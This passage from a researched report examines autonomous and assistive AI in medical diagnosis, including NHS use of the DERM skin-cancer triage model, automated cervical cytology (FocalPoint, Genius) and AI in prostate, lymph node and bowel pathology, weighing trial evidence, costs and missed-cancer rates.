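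Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. This would work much better for chest X-rays than for mammograms. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and clears 20,000 could have radiologists read 2,000 of them. At the rates in Storey's trial, they would find about five serious misses and 120 disagreements of any kind. If the disagreements doubled, staff could notice within weeks. A 10% sample of the screening service's cleared mammograms would contain about one cancer a year, too few to show a trend.

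Nash and colleagues also say that radiologists who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need practice at recognising it. Mixing the sample of cleared X-rays back into the ordinary worklist could help by giving both groups that practice.

Patients are much less willing to accept this arrangement than AI in general. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. People might answer differently if they knew how long they would wait without it, or how rarely a human reader finds anything in the exams a model clears.

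Before a breast screening programme leaves any examination unread, it can measure how many cancers it would miss locally. It could adopt MASAI's rule and count the cancers that the single reader finds in the examinations with the lowest AI scores. At MASAI's rate, 100,000 low-scoring examinations would contain about 20 such cancers, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 50%. Hiding the score from the reader for some of these examinations would show whether readers look less carefully when they expect a normal result.

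## Triage of suspected skin cancer in the NHS

The NHS already allows a model to clear a patient with a skin lesion without any clinician looking at the image, which it does not yet allow for chest X-rays. The model, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), is made by the London company Skin Analytics and sorts patients whom family doctors (GPs) have urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. DERM flags about 95% of the cancers among the lesions it can assess. It is much less certain how DERM compares with a dermatologist looking at the same photographs, a service many hospitals already offer.

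### From referral to discharge

NHS dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. Around 60% are urgent referrals for suspected cancer, but only about 6% of those lead to a confirmed skin cancer. Hospitals should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. In 2023/24, 120,000 of more than 650,000 urgent patients waited longer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

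At hospitals that use DERM, the patient's first appointment is at an imaging clinic, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022). Staff record the patient's consent and medical history, then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a high-quality magnifying lens. DERM assesses only this close-up image. It classifies the lesion as one of seven types: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma (SCC), basal cell carcinoma (BCC), Bowen's disease (a very early cancer in the skin's outer layer), actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer), atypical mole, or benign. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM returns the most serious.

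If DERM classes all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review, with written advice to seek help if anything changes. DERM can't diagnose cancer alone, and it defers every other case to an NHS dermatologist, who reviews the images and history remotely. The dermatologist may discharge the patient, arrange a clinic visit or book surgery.

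The harm from wrongly clearing a lesion depends on the type of cancer. Nearly everyone with stage 1 melanoma survives at least five years, compared with 30% at stage 4. Squamous cell carcinoma spreads in up to 5% of cases. Basal cell carcinoma, by far the most common, rarely spreads but can destroy the surrounding tissue if left untreated for a long time.

DERM is for adults only. It can't assess lesions on palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, or lesions hidden by hair, and studies have excluded tattooed or scarred skin. Patients with several suspicious lesions or a previous skin cancer often go straight to a face-to-face appointment. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, according to the *Committee discussion* from NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use.

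### With and without a second read

DERM has two modes. In the autonomous mode, a patient can be discharged on DERM's benign result alone. In the other, a dermatologist checks every lesion that DERM judges benign, a check the NHS calls a second read. The dermatologist may work for the hospital or for Skin Analytics. NICE's *The technologies* gives the price of DERM as £30 per referral, plus £17 if a Skin Analytics dermatologist does the second read.

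Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) appraised the evidence independently for NICE in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*. Their report includes data from Birmingham and West Suffolk, where second readers checked DERM's benign results in 2022.

| Share of all cases | Birmingham | West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|
| DERM could not assess | 25% | 17% |
| DERM deferred to a dermatologist | 44% | 62% |
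| DERM judged benign | 31% | 22% |
| Second reader then discharged | 19% | 11% |

The second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed, which removed nearly half of the saving. Neither hospital found a cancer among the lesions DERM had judged benign, so on these figures alone the second read seems unnecessary.

Data from Leicestershire, however, imply that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98%, catching three in five of the cancers DERM had cleared. In a larger set of records from Birmingham and London, Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM would clear 5,230 of every 10,000 eligible lesions, including 80 that needed a specialist. If second readers caught three in five of those 80, they would find 48, or one for every 109 reads. At £17 a read, each would cost about £1,900 to find. Most would be BCCs. Finding one melanoma or SCC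 would take about 440 reads and cost about £7,400.

In Córdoba, by comparison, radiologists would have had to make about 3,600 reads to find one breast cancer that the model had cleared. The case for keeping a human reader is therefore much stronger for DERM, although second readers also send many harmless lesions for further review.

The expected share of discharges depends on whether it is measured among eligible lesions, all lesions or patients. Walton and colleagues estimate that about half of eligible lesions could be discharged, or roughly 39% of all lesions if a quarter are ineligible. NHS England expects about 30% of cases to be discharged. A patient with two lesions can be discharged only if both are benign, which also lowers the share of patients discharged.

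### Why 99.8% and 98.9% are hard to compare

The best-known evidence for DERM is a comparison of negative predictive values (NPVs) in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health. DERM's NPV was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. Skin Analytics reported this result under the headline *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*.

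As in mammography, an NPV means little without the rate of disease. If 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, discharging everyone without an examination would give an NPV of 94%. But the white paper's NPVs cover only melanoma, which made up 2.5% of the lesions, so discharging everyone there would give an NPV of 97.5%. The table below shows how much the definition of disease matters. Its last two rows come from the records that Walton and colleagues analysed.

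| What counts as disease | Share of lesions | NPV if everyone were discharged | DERM's NPV | Share of these lesions DERM would clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 2.5% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 4.8% |
| Melanoma, SCC and rarer cancers | 6.1% | 94% | 99.6% | About 3% |
| The above plus BCC and Bowen's disease | 17.9% | 82% | 98.5% | 4.5% |

The national figure of 6% is close to the figure in the second row, so it probably leaves out most BCCs. DERM labelled 59 of the 835 melanomas in the white paper as something else. It still sent 19 of those for review as other suspicious lesions, but would have cleared the remaining 40, of which 25 were early forms confined to the top layer of the skin.

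The dermatologists' 98.9% and DERM's figure come from different patients. For the dermatologists, Edge Health pooled two published studies with 1,714 lesions in total, chosen because melanoma was about as common in them as in the DERM data. DERM's figure comes from the 33,693 lesions at ten NHS services that remained after staff set aside those DERM could not assess. Many of the lesions counted as harmless in that set had no biopsy, so a few may have been missed melanomas.

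There is also reason to doubt the 98.9% itself. DERM labelled 80% of lesions as something other than melanoma. If dermatologists did the same and 1.1% of those lesions were melanomas, they would have missed about a third of the melanomas in the two studies. In a direct comparison with DERM, described below, face-to-face dermatologists missed only about 6% of skin cancers. The two results measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough that the white paper is not good evidence that DERM is better than a dermatologist.

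The white paper contains some evidence that DERM and dermatologists complement each other. It describes 106 lesions that DERM labelled as melanoma and hospital dermatologists first judged benign from the images. All 106 patients had biopsies and the right care, some after a delay. Edge Health suggests that DERM's label may have led to the urgent review of at least 91 of them.

### Compared with a dermatologist looking at photographs

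Two British studies tested DERM and dermatologists on the same lesions. DERM-003 compared DERM with face-to-face assessment, and DERM-005 compared it with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs remotely.

| | DERM-005: DERM | DERM-005: teledermatology | DERM-003: DERM | DERM-003: face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 782 | 782 | 585 | 585 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
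| Specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

DERM's sensitivity and the dermatologists' were too close to tell which was higher. In DERM-005, DERM's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%, and neither study tested for equivalence. DERM's low specificity in DERM-003 is clearer, since it would have deferred more than half of the lesions without cancer, while dermatologists flagged fewer than a quarter. That comparison may favour the dermatologists, because one dermatologist's opinion was treated as the correct diagnosis for lesions without a biopsy.

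NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* says DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists compared with teledermatology alone. This means dermatologists could look at about half as many sets of photographs for eligible lesions, since under teledermatology alone they look at every set. The similar specificities in DERM-005 give no reason to expect that DERM would discharge many more patients than a dermatologist looking at photographs would, and NICE's committee reached much the same view.

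In practice, DERM and the dermatologist work in sequence, so a cancer stays on the pathway only if DERM flags it and the dermatologist then agrees. If their errors were independent, the DERM-005 sensitivities would combine to about 91% (0.94 × 0.97), lower than either alone. The true figure could be higher or lower. Walton and colleagues found no good data on the accuracy of the whole pathway, which matters more than DERM's own sensitivity when comparing DERM with teledermatology.

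The financial case is just as uncertain, because estimates of teledermatology's specificity range from 35% to 84%. Among 10,000 patients without cancer, teledermatology would wrongly refer 6,500 at 35% specificity and 1,600 at 84%. DERM could save a great deal of money if the lower estimate is right, but very little if the higher one is.

Walton and colleagues published their report in February 2026, but they searched for studies in late 2023, and those studies used older versions of DERM. All the studies left out some otherwise eligible participants (16% to 27% where the rate was known), which probably made DERM look more accurate. Walton and colleagues call its accuracy promising and its effect on patients and services uncertain.

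### Few cancers in black or brown skin

NICE notes that DERM missed no cancers in company data from patients with brown or black skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, patients with these skin types had 94 lesions with a final diagnosis. Only three were cancerous or precancerous: one BCC, one case of Bowen's disease and one actinic keratosis. DERM flagged all three, but a system that missed 60% of such lesions would still flag all three about 6% of the time.

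DERM also recognised only 39 of 88 benign lesions (44%) in this group, compared with 71.5% across all skin types in the larger records from Birmingham and London. The numbers are small and the versions of DERM may differ, but patients with darker skin may face more unnecessary reviews.

More data on people with black or brown skin will come slowly. In NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), they account for about 3% of all the data. Their share of the cancers is much smaller, since less than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Skin Analytics says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers. At that rate, at most about 125 would be in these groups, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

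Skin Analytics argues that clinicians also diagnose these patients less accurately, and that the patients more often end up on slow, non-urgent waiting lists. If so, a second read by a clinician protects them only imperfectly. People from these groups are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM can't assess.

### NICE's recommendation for three years

In draft guidance in August 2024, NICE's committee recommended only more research. Stakeholders challenged the decision, and a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which weighs likely benefits against risks that a service can manage. In May 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years, with these conditions and safeguards:

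- Skin Analytics must generate the missing evidence and report to NICE every year.
- DERM must have the necessary regulatory and NHS digital approvals.
- A healthcare professional should review results for people with black or brown skin.
- Services should monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add further checks, such as a second read, where needed.

NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance if the company does not produce the evidence. The evidence must compare DERM plus teledermatology with teledermatology alone on accuracy, the number of face-to-face appointments and the share of lesions each can assess. It must also cover what happens to benign lesions, including how many patients move to a non-urgent dermatology queue.

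NHS England adds that patients should give informed consent, and that new sites should consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local practice. It does not set a numerical threshold for confidence, but a hospital could reasonably set one, such as the maximum number of cancers it will accept per 1,000 lesions that DERM classifies as benign.

It is less clear who will collect the comparison data. NHS England wants hospitals to record their use of dermatologists before and after they introduce DERM. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that only the company has to collect the data and that hospitals need not take part. The same page cites the government's ten-year health plan, under which AI triage will be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029 if NICE approves. NICE's three years end in May 2028, so if the comparison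 is late or weak, NICE would have to judge a system that hospitals already depend on.

### Objections from dermatologists

The British Association of Dermatologists supports diagnostic AI if it does not worsen existing pressures or inequalities. It had earlier disagreed with Skin Analytics, partly over who should act as the company's second readers. According to Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the Association argued that they should belong to each hospital's own cancer team, and the company replied that the guidance behind this was 17 years old and not mandatory. The Association also warned about paying for photography twice. NICE responds that hospitals will bear most of these costs anyway as they expand teledermatology.

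A more serious medical objection is that patients told their lesion is benign may still need a diagnosis. DERM recognises only a few types of harmless lesion, while a dermatologist might identify a painful inflammatory condition and start treatment at the same visit. A patient whom DERM discharges may have to join another queue for that. NICE's *Safety considerations*, from an earlier briefing, also warned that such products might miss rare cancers, and DERM has no category for Merkel cell carcinoma, which is rarer and more aggressive than melanoma.

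Dermatologists also point out that they can examine the whole body in a face-to-face visit and find lesions the patient had not noticed. Clinical experts told NICE that staff shortages already make whole-body examinations impractical, which weakens this argument against DERM.

Opinions differ among people who have used the system. In Leicestershire, only 17% of consultants who answered a survey thought AI could reliably tell benign from malignant lesions, and the same share saw no need for a second read. The survey's response rate is unknown. In another evaluation, 18 healthcare professionals at four NHS trusts were more favourable and would accept ending second reads if the data supported it. Many patients liked the speed but still wanted a dermatologist involved.

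### Use in late 2026

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts in England use DERM and that all 18 trusts in the South East are starting to introduce it under a three-year programme. There appears to be no published count of trusts that use it without a second read, so the number of trusts with DERM is weak evidence of how many patients are discharged without a clinician seeing their images.

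Skin Analytics expects the South East to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, which it says would free 13,500 consultant hours a year. Elsewhere in its announcement, it puts the share at up to 40%. These forecasts come from the company's modelling.

The latest results also come from the company's own monitoring, which covers more than 250,000 patients. The company reports that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and that 99.5% of its benign results are correct (its negative predictive value). With 25,000 cancers found, these figures would mean that DERM wrongly cleared about 500 cancers among roughly 100,000 benign results, though second readers presumably caught some of them. An independent evaluation of patients discharged without a second read would be far more informative.

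Such an evaluation needs long follow-up. Edge Health found 24 lesions for which patients returned after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged them. Patients returned after 16 months on average, and 11 of the lesions were melanomas, SCCs or BCCs by then, though some may have changed in the meantime.

A trust that stops routine second reads could still have dermatologists check a random sample, as radiologists might for chest X-rays. At the rate Walton and colleagues found, 1,000 lesions that DERM had judged benign would include about 15 that needed a specialist, and second readers might catch nine of them. A few thousand reads would be enough to detect a large rise in the number caught.

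## Automated review of cervical slides and tissue samples

In 1998, before DERM, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a device called AutoPap to close patients' cases without human review by passing up to a quarter of cervical smears as normal. An English trial of AutoPap's successor found very little disease among the slides that device set aside. Systems for tissue samples are newer, and so far they have reduced the number of laboratory tests more reliably than the time spent reading samples.

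### How AutoPap and FocalPoint set slides aside

In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained screener then searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. A slide can hold hundreds of thousands of cells. Before laboratories began testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, about 19 in 20 slides were normal.

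At the end of 1997, the FDA still allowed AutoPap and a rival machine, PAPNET, only to recheck smears that a person had already read as negative, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. AutoPap's maker, NeoPath, wanted its machine to read slides before people did. The FDA's advisers had rejected this in September 1996, and the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports. The FDA approved this use in May 1998. Under the terms listed in Beudamed, a database of medical devices, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, and it also picked out at least 15% for a second review.

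The device later became FocalPoint. It scans each slide, estimates how likely it is to contain abnormal cells and ranks the slides by that likelihood. The laboratory can report the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative and archive them unread. For most of the others, a motorised microscope shows the screener ten places on the slide. If anything there looks abnormal, the screener reads the whole slide.

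The ThinPrep Imaging System, made by the American company Hologic, only guides the screener. It selects 22 fields on every slide, and the screener looks at all of them. It doesn't rank slides, so it can't set any aside. Guided reading is a form of decision support, with the added risk that the screener, who normally sees only the selected fields, could miss abnormal cells elsewhere on the slide.

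### The MAVARIC trial in Manchester

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared both products with ordinary manual reading. The researchers collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009 and included 72,837 of them. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and guided reading. When the two readings differed, the worse result determined the woman's care.

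Women with a high-grade abnormality went straight to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Those with a low-grade abnormality went only if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. The main outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

| | Guided reading, both products | No further review, FocalPoint only |
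|---|---|---|
| Slides affected | All | 22% |
| CIN2+ missed | 8% fewer cases found than by manual reading (range 5% to 15%) | 3.1% of detected cases |
| Work saved | Screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day | No one reads these slides |
| Cost of reading manually instead, per extra case found | At least £5,000 | £2,500 |

Guided reading cut the time per slide by about 40% but missed more disease. In most of the missed cases, the machine had selected fields containing the abnormal cells, but the screener passed over them. Screeners also found the work more monotonous and preferred manual reading. At the manufacturers' prices, each case of CIN2+ cost almost the same to find either way, £2,892 with guided reading and £2,838 without. Kitchener and colleagues therefore recommended against guided reading.

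They were much more positive about leaving slides unread. At the trial's disease rate, 10,000 slides would include 146 from women with CIN2+. FocalPoint would set aside 2,200 slides, including those of four or five of these women, whereas a random 2,200 would include those of 32. FocalPoint missed a smaller share of disease when it set slides aside unread than when it guided a human reader, but it set aside only the slides it ranked as lowest risk.

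The 3.1% excludes any disease that the human readers also missed. The saving was modest. Reading the unread slides manually would have found extra cases at £2,500 each, slightly less than the average cost of finding a case in the trial. Kitchener and colleagues thought laboratories could keep some quick manual checks and still save staff time. The English screening programme later approved the no-further-review option, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*.

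### HPV testing removed most of the easy slides

In 2015, the UK National Screening Committee recommended testing every sample for HPV first (*Adult screening programme*). All four UK nations now do this, and laboratories examine cells mainly when the test is positive, according to *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) from the Institute of Biomedical Science, the professional body for laboratory scientists.

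Like FocalPoint's no-further-review category, the HPV test reduces the number of slides screeners must read, but on a much larger scale, because it clears most women without anyone looking at their cells. England screened about 3.6 million women in 2008–09, when nearly every sample was examined under a microscope. Setting aside 22% of those samples would have spared screeners about 800,000 slides a year. With HPV testing first, English laboratories now read an estimated 479,125 slides a year, about 3.1 million fewer than in 2008–09.

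The remaining slides are riskier to leave unread. Suppose 15% of HPV-positive women had CIN2+, ten times the rate in MAVARIC. If FocalPoint still set aside 22% of slides and missed 3.1% of the disease, one in 47 unread slides would come from a woman with CIN2+, compared with about one in 480 before. In practice, it would probably set aside fewer slides. A miss may also be less serious, because the UK NSC recommended in 2019 that HPV-positive women with normal cells return after 12 months. In the MAVARIC years, women with a normal result waited three to five years.

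The main argument for automation in Britain is now that it would help laboratories read the remaining slides faster. A 2024 survey cited by IBMS found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts. In England, 89% of women received their result within 14 days in 2023–24, against a target of 98%.

### Faster reading with Genius

Hologic's newer product, Genius, scans the whole slide and shows the reader a gallery of the cells its AI has selected. IBMS reports a model of the English workload in which Genius cut reading and reporting time from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes per slide. That would save 71,309 staff hours a year, or 69%.

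The estimate depends mostly on the reading times used. It assumes that Genius is as accurate as manual reading and leaves out the full time needed for scanning, training and running the system. Slides that the scanner can't handle affect the estimate less, since the saving would still be about 66% if 4% of slides had to go back to the microscope. IBMS, which worked with Hologic on an earlier paper, wants the NHS to begin controlled use with independent evaluation. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, provided that a validation study shows non-inferiority, while the UK NSC is still reviewing the evidence.

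The gain appears smaller in routine use in Texas. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 512,177 cases at a Dallas laboratory that switched to Genius in August 2024. Cytologists there read the slides and pass some to pathologists.

| | Before Genius | After Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per cytologist per day | 74.5 | 94.7 |
| Cytologists' reviews per day | 748 | 758 |
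| Pathologists' reviews per day | 106 | 145 |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Hours until a normal result | 78.7 | 64.9 |

Each cytologist read 27% more slides, equivalent to spending 21% less time on each. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, a timing exercise, had reported a larger reduction, from 138 seconds with the ThinPrep Imaging System to 70 with Genius. One reason for the gap may be that cytologists have other duties that Genius doesn't speed up.

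Some of the 27% may not be due to Genius. Weatherhead and colleagues followed eight cytologists individually. The four more experienced ones read 5% to 17% more slides a day after the switch. The other four roughly doubled their output, but their records began only seven months before the switch, and they might have become faster anyway.

Pathologists' reviews rose by 37%, so some of the work moved to more senior staff, as happens when a mammography model sends more cases to arbitration. Most of the additional abnormal results were in the mildest category. Without biopsy results, nobody can tell whether the laboratory found more disease or sent more healthy women for tests. One of the study's authors works for Hologic. About 94% of the slides in Dallas were normal, so a British laboratory that reads mainly HPV-positive samples shouldn't expect the same gain.

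### How accurate AI cytology is

Guided readers in MAVARIC missed disease, but newer systems seem to help inexperienced readers find more of it. In a randomised crossover trial in China, four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read slides from 1,920 women with and without AI. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that their sensitivity was 85.7% with AI and 71.3% without it, and that specificity was similar. The trial doesn't show whether experts would benefit.

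Models working alone tend to raise more false alarms than experts do. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) compared a model with senior cytopathologists in community screening. The model's sensitivity was 87.8% and the cytopathologists' was 85.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's specificity was lower, at 83.1% compared with 90.1%, so it would flag 700 more women for every 10,000 who are healthy. In a separate reading test, using the model cut reading time from 218 seconds to 30.

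*Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that photographs each slide at up to 40 depths to distinguish overlapping cells, then counts the abnormal ones. On 1,124 slides from four Japanese centres, the AUC for high-grade lesions or cancer ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Results were similar for the two main methods of preparing slides, SurePath and ThinPrep. An early version mistook a harmless type of cell for low-grade lesions. Correcting this helped most at a community screening centre, where the women were younger and these cells were more common.

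Although the title calls the system autonomous, Nitta and colleagues did not report how much disease it would miss if a laboratory left a given share of slides unread. They also judged it mainly against human readings of the same slides. When they used HPV infection as the standard, the system did better than human readers who counted even the mildest abnormality as positive, but slightly worse than those who counted only low-grade lesions and above. MAVARIC is 15 years old and based on a different screening programme, but it is better evidence about what happens when nobody reads a slide.

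### Sorting, checking and ruling out tissue samples

A tissue sample reaches the pathologist as thin slices on a slide, coloured with a standard stain. If the pathologist is still unsure after examining the slide, they can order immunohistochemistry, which uses further stains to mark particular proteins but costs money and delays the report. A laboratory can use a model at several points in this process, with very different effects on the work.

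In **pre-screening**, the model sorts the slides before the pathologist sees them. Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues tried this on a backlog at an NHS hospital in Taunton (*Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow*, 2023). The model identified cancers and precancerous growths with a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 93.0%, so the hospital could report the urgent cases first. Pathologists still had to read every case. Sorting can save specialists' time if less specialised colleagues read the low-risk cases. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a system that sent 98.9% of the most serious bowel polyps to specialists and classified 83% of normal or low-grade ones as not needing priority review.

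In **second reading**, the model checks cases that a person has already read. *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation* (Ko, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents a daily check of this kind for stomach and bowel biopsies in South Korea. *Implementing 100% quality control in a cervical cytology workflow* (Rivera Rolon and Santa‐Rosario) describes a laboratory in Puerto Rico that uses AI to recheck all its cervical slides. Like the safety net in mammography, such checks can catch errors but add work.

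Only **rule-out** removes the pathologist's reading altogether. Most trials in working hospitals have instead tested second reading or decision support.

### Prostate biopsies at three English hospitals

In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), Browning, Colling and colleagues introduced Paige Prostate in stages at three NHS hospitals. The product marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade, which indicates how aggressive a cancer is. The study included 1,613 cases, of which 1,049 were reported with AI. Some of its authors were Paige employees.

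At two of the hospitals, the model first acted as a second reader for 386 cases. The pathologist recorded a diagnosis before seeing the model's output. The study's rules required another pathologist's opinion in 142 cases (37%) because the first pathologist and the model disagreed. Pathologists changed 21 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes affected only the grade, and five of the 21 might have altered the patient's care, or about one for every 28 extra opinions. The third hospital stopped this stage after 11 cases because the second opinions and the study's data entry took too long.

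One of the five was a small cancer that the pathologist had first called benign. The pathologist had already noticed the spot and was considering a special stain, but expected the model to flag it. The stain might well have revealed the cancer without AI.

These results are much less dramatic than those from the laboratory. In a test with 18 pathologists, Paige raised sensitivity from 88.7% to 96.6%, according to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*. The pathologists in the English study were prostate specialists, who probably missed fewer cancers to begin with. For specialists, AI seems to change grades more often than diagnoses. In a Dutch study, *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, it changed the grade of 16.5% of tumours, but in 98.6% of samples specialists with and without AI agreed on whether there was a tumour. Neither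 study shows whether the new grades predicted patients' outcomes better.

In the final stage, pathologists at all three hospitals could consult the model while reading. Browning and colleagues compared this stage with the period before AI.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with special stains, before AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with special stains, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
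| Change in time to final report | −30 hours | +6 hours, could be chance | −29 hours, could be chance |

Stain use fell at all three hospitals, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses, which makes this the study's most convincing result. The effect on speed is less certain. The time to a final report includes waiting for stains and other delays, so a faster report doesn't prove that pathologists spent less time reading slides.

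The same data suggest that prostate biopsies are poorly suited to rule-out. About three-quarters of these patients had cancer, so there were few normal cases to clear. The model judged 174 of 990 cases benign across the two AI stages at the hospitals that completed them. Pathologists disagreed on 17 of these, diagnosing cancer in two and finding suspicious changes in 15. Clearing all 174 unread would have removed 18% of the work, but about one in ten of the cleared patients would have received a wrong result.

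### Special stains in Utrecht

Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, tested whether AI could reduce the use of special stains. In both, the hospital alternated every two weeks between reading slides with and without AI.

Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, studied 82 patients with suspected prostate cancer. Among patients in whom pathologists found cancer, the risk of needing special stains was 45% lower with AI. The trial saved 34 stains at €50 each, or €1,700. Pathologists did not read slides faster with AI, taking a median of 139 seconds per slide compared with 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

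The trial changed both whether pathologists used AI and when they got special stains. Without AI, they had the stains from the start, but with AI they ordered them only when they needed them or when a slide looked negative. A hospital might avoid many of the same stains without AI by waiting for pathologists to request them. The English results are better evidence that the model helps, because many of those cases had no special stains even before AI.

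The other trial involved sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 specimens read using a model from the company Visiopharm with 90 read without it. Dutch guidelines require special stains whenever the pathologist sees no cancer on the ordinary slides, so the model could save stains only by helping the pathologist find cancer on those slides. In the AI group, 75 specimens contained no cancer and still needed stains.

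Pathologists needed stains to find cancer in 40% of the cancerous specimens they reviewed with AI and 44% of those they reviewed without it. These rates are nearly the same, but the AI group happened to have fewer large deposits, which are the easiest to see. After adjusting for size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimated a 32% reduction in the need for stains, with a range from 12% to 65%, though this finding depends heavily on the adjustment.

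Reading took 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. This is the clearest sign in these trials that AI can speed up a pathologist's reading, but it is based on 27 timings, 23 of them from the same person.

A laboratory could save far more stains by trusting the model's negative results. On its own, the model found all 17 large deposits and 23 of the 24 small ones, but only 8 of 18 specimens with isolated tumour cells. Such cells could have affected treatment in five of those 18 patients, all of whom had received drug treatment before surgery. A cautious rule might therefore keep the stains for patients who have had such treatment and drop them for others whose slides both the pathologist and the model classify as clear, though the trial did not test this.

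### Bowel biopsies that no pathologist would read

Bowel biopsies are better suited to rule-out because so many are normal. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, examined the mistakes of IGUANA, a model meant to report normal bowel biopsies automatically. They used 5,054 old slides from 2,080 patients at an NHS trust in Coventry, 42% of them abnormal.

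IGUANA wrongly cleared 220 slides, about one in ten of the abnormal ones, and 7.9% of patients had at least one such slide. It flagged only 116 normal slides. By these figures, about 3,000 slides, or 60%, would have gone unread, compared with 22% for FocalPoint.

To find out what the errors would have meant for patients, a clinical team reviewed the 129 affected cases in which IGUANA had assessed every bowel sample.

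| Harm if the error had occurred in practice | Cases |
|---|---|
| None | 114 |
| Minimal, such as a delay of less than three months | 10 |
| Minor, such as a longer delay | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

The major harm would have come from missing a cancer with an unusual appearance. If the remaining affected patients had suffered harm at the same rate, the total would have been about 19 of the 2,080, or one in 110. Poor image quality explains few of the errors, since reviewers found it in only 6 of 218 missed slides. Small areas of disease were the most common difficulty.

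The low rate of harm depends partly on how the hospital uses the result. Forty errors were harmless because another sample from the same patient showed the disease. A laboratory could let the model close a case only when all the patient's samples look normal. The pathologist would then see the missed slide along with the flagged one, but would also have to read more normal slides.

IGUANA's ranking was almost as good at other hospitals, with an average AUC of 0.97 on three outside datasets compared with 0.98 in Coventry. But the review of harm covered only Coventry, and the reviewers knew the original diagnoses. No prospective trial appears to have tested automatically reporting normal bowel biopsies. A hospital could start with a silent trial and have its own clinicians grade every wrongly cleared case for harm in the same way.

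## How clinicians' reading changes when a model selects the cases

In several studies, readers became more suspicious when more of their cases were cancers, missed more cancers that the model had also missed, and dismissed many of the model's correct flags. Most simulations of deferral nevertheless assume that clinicians will read the deferred cases exactly as they did before. How large these changes are in ordinary practice is uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from test sets. Hardly anyone has measured the slower effects on fatigue, skill and training.

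### Sixteen seconds for an examination tagged normal

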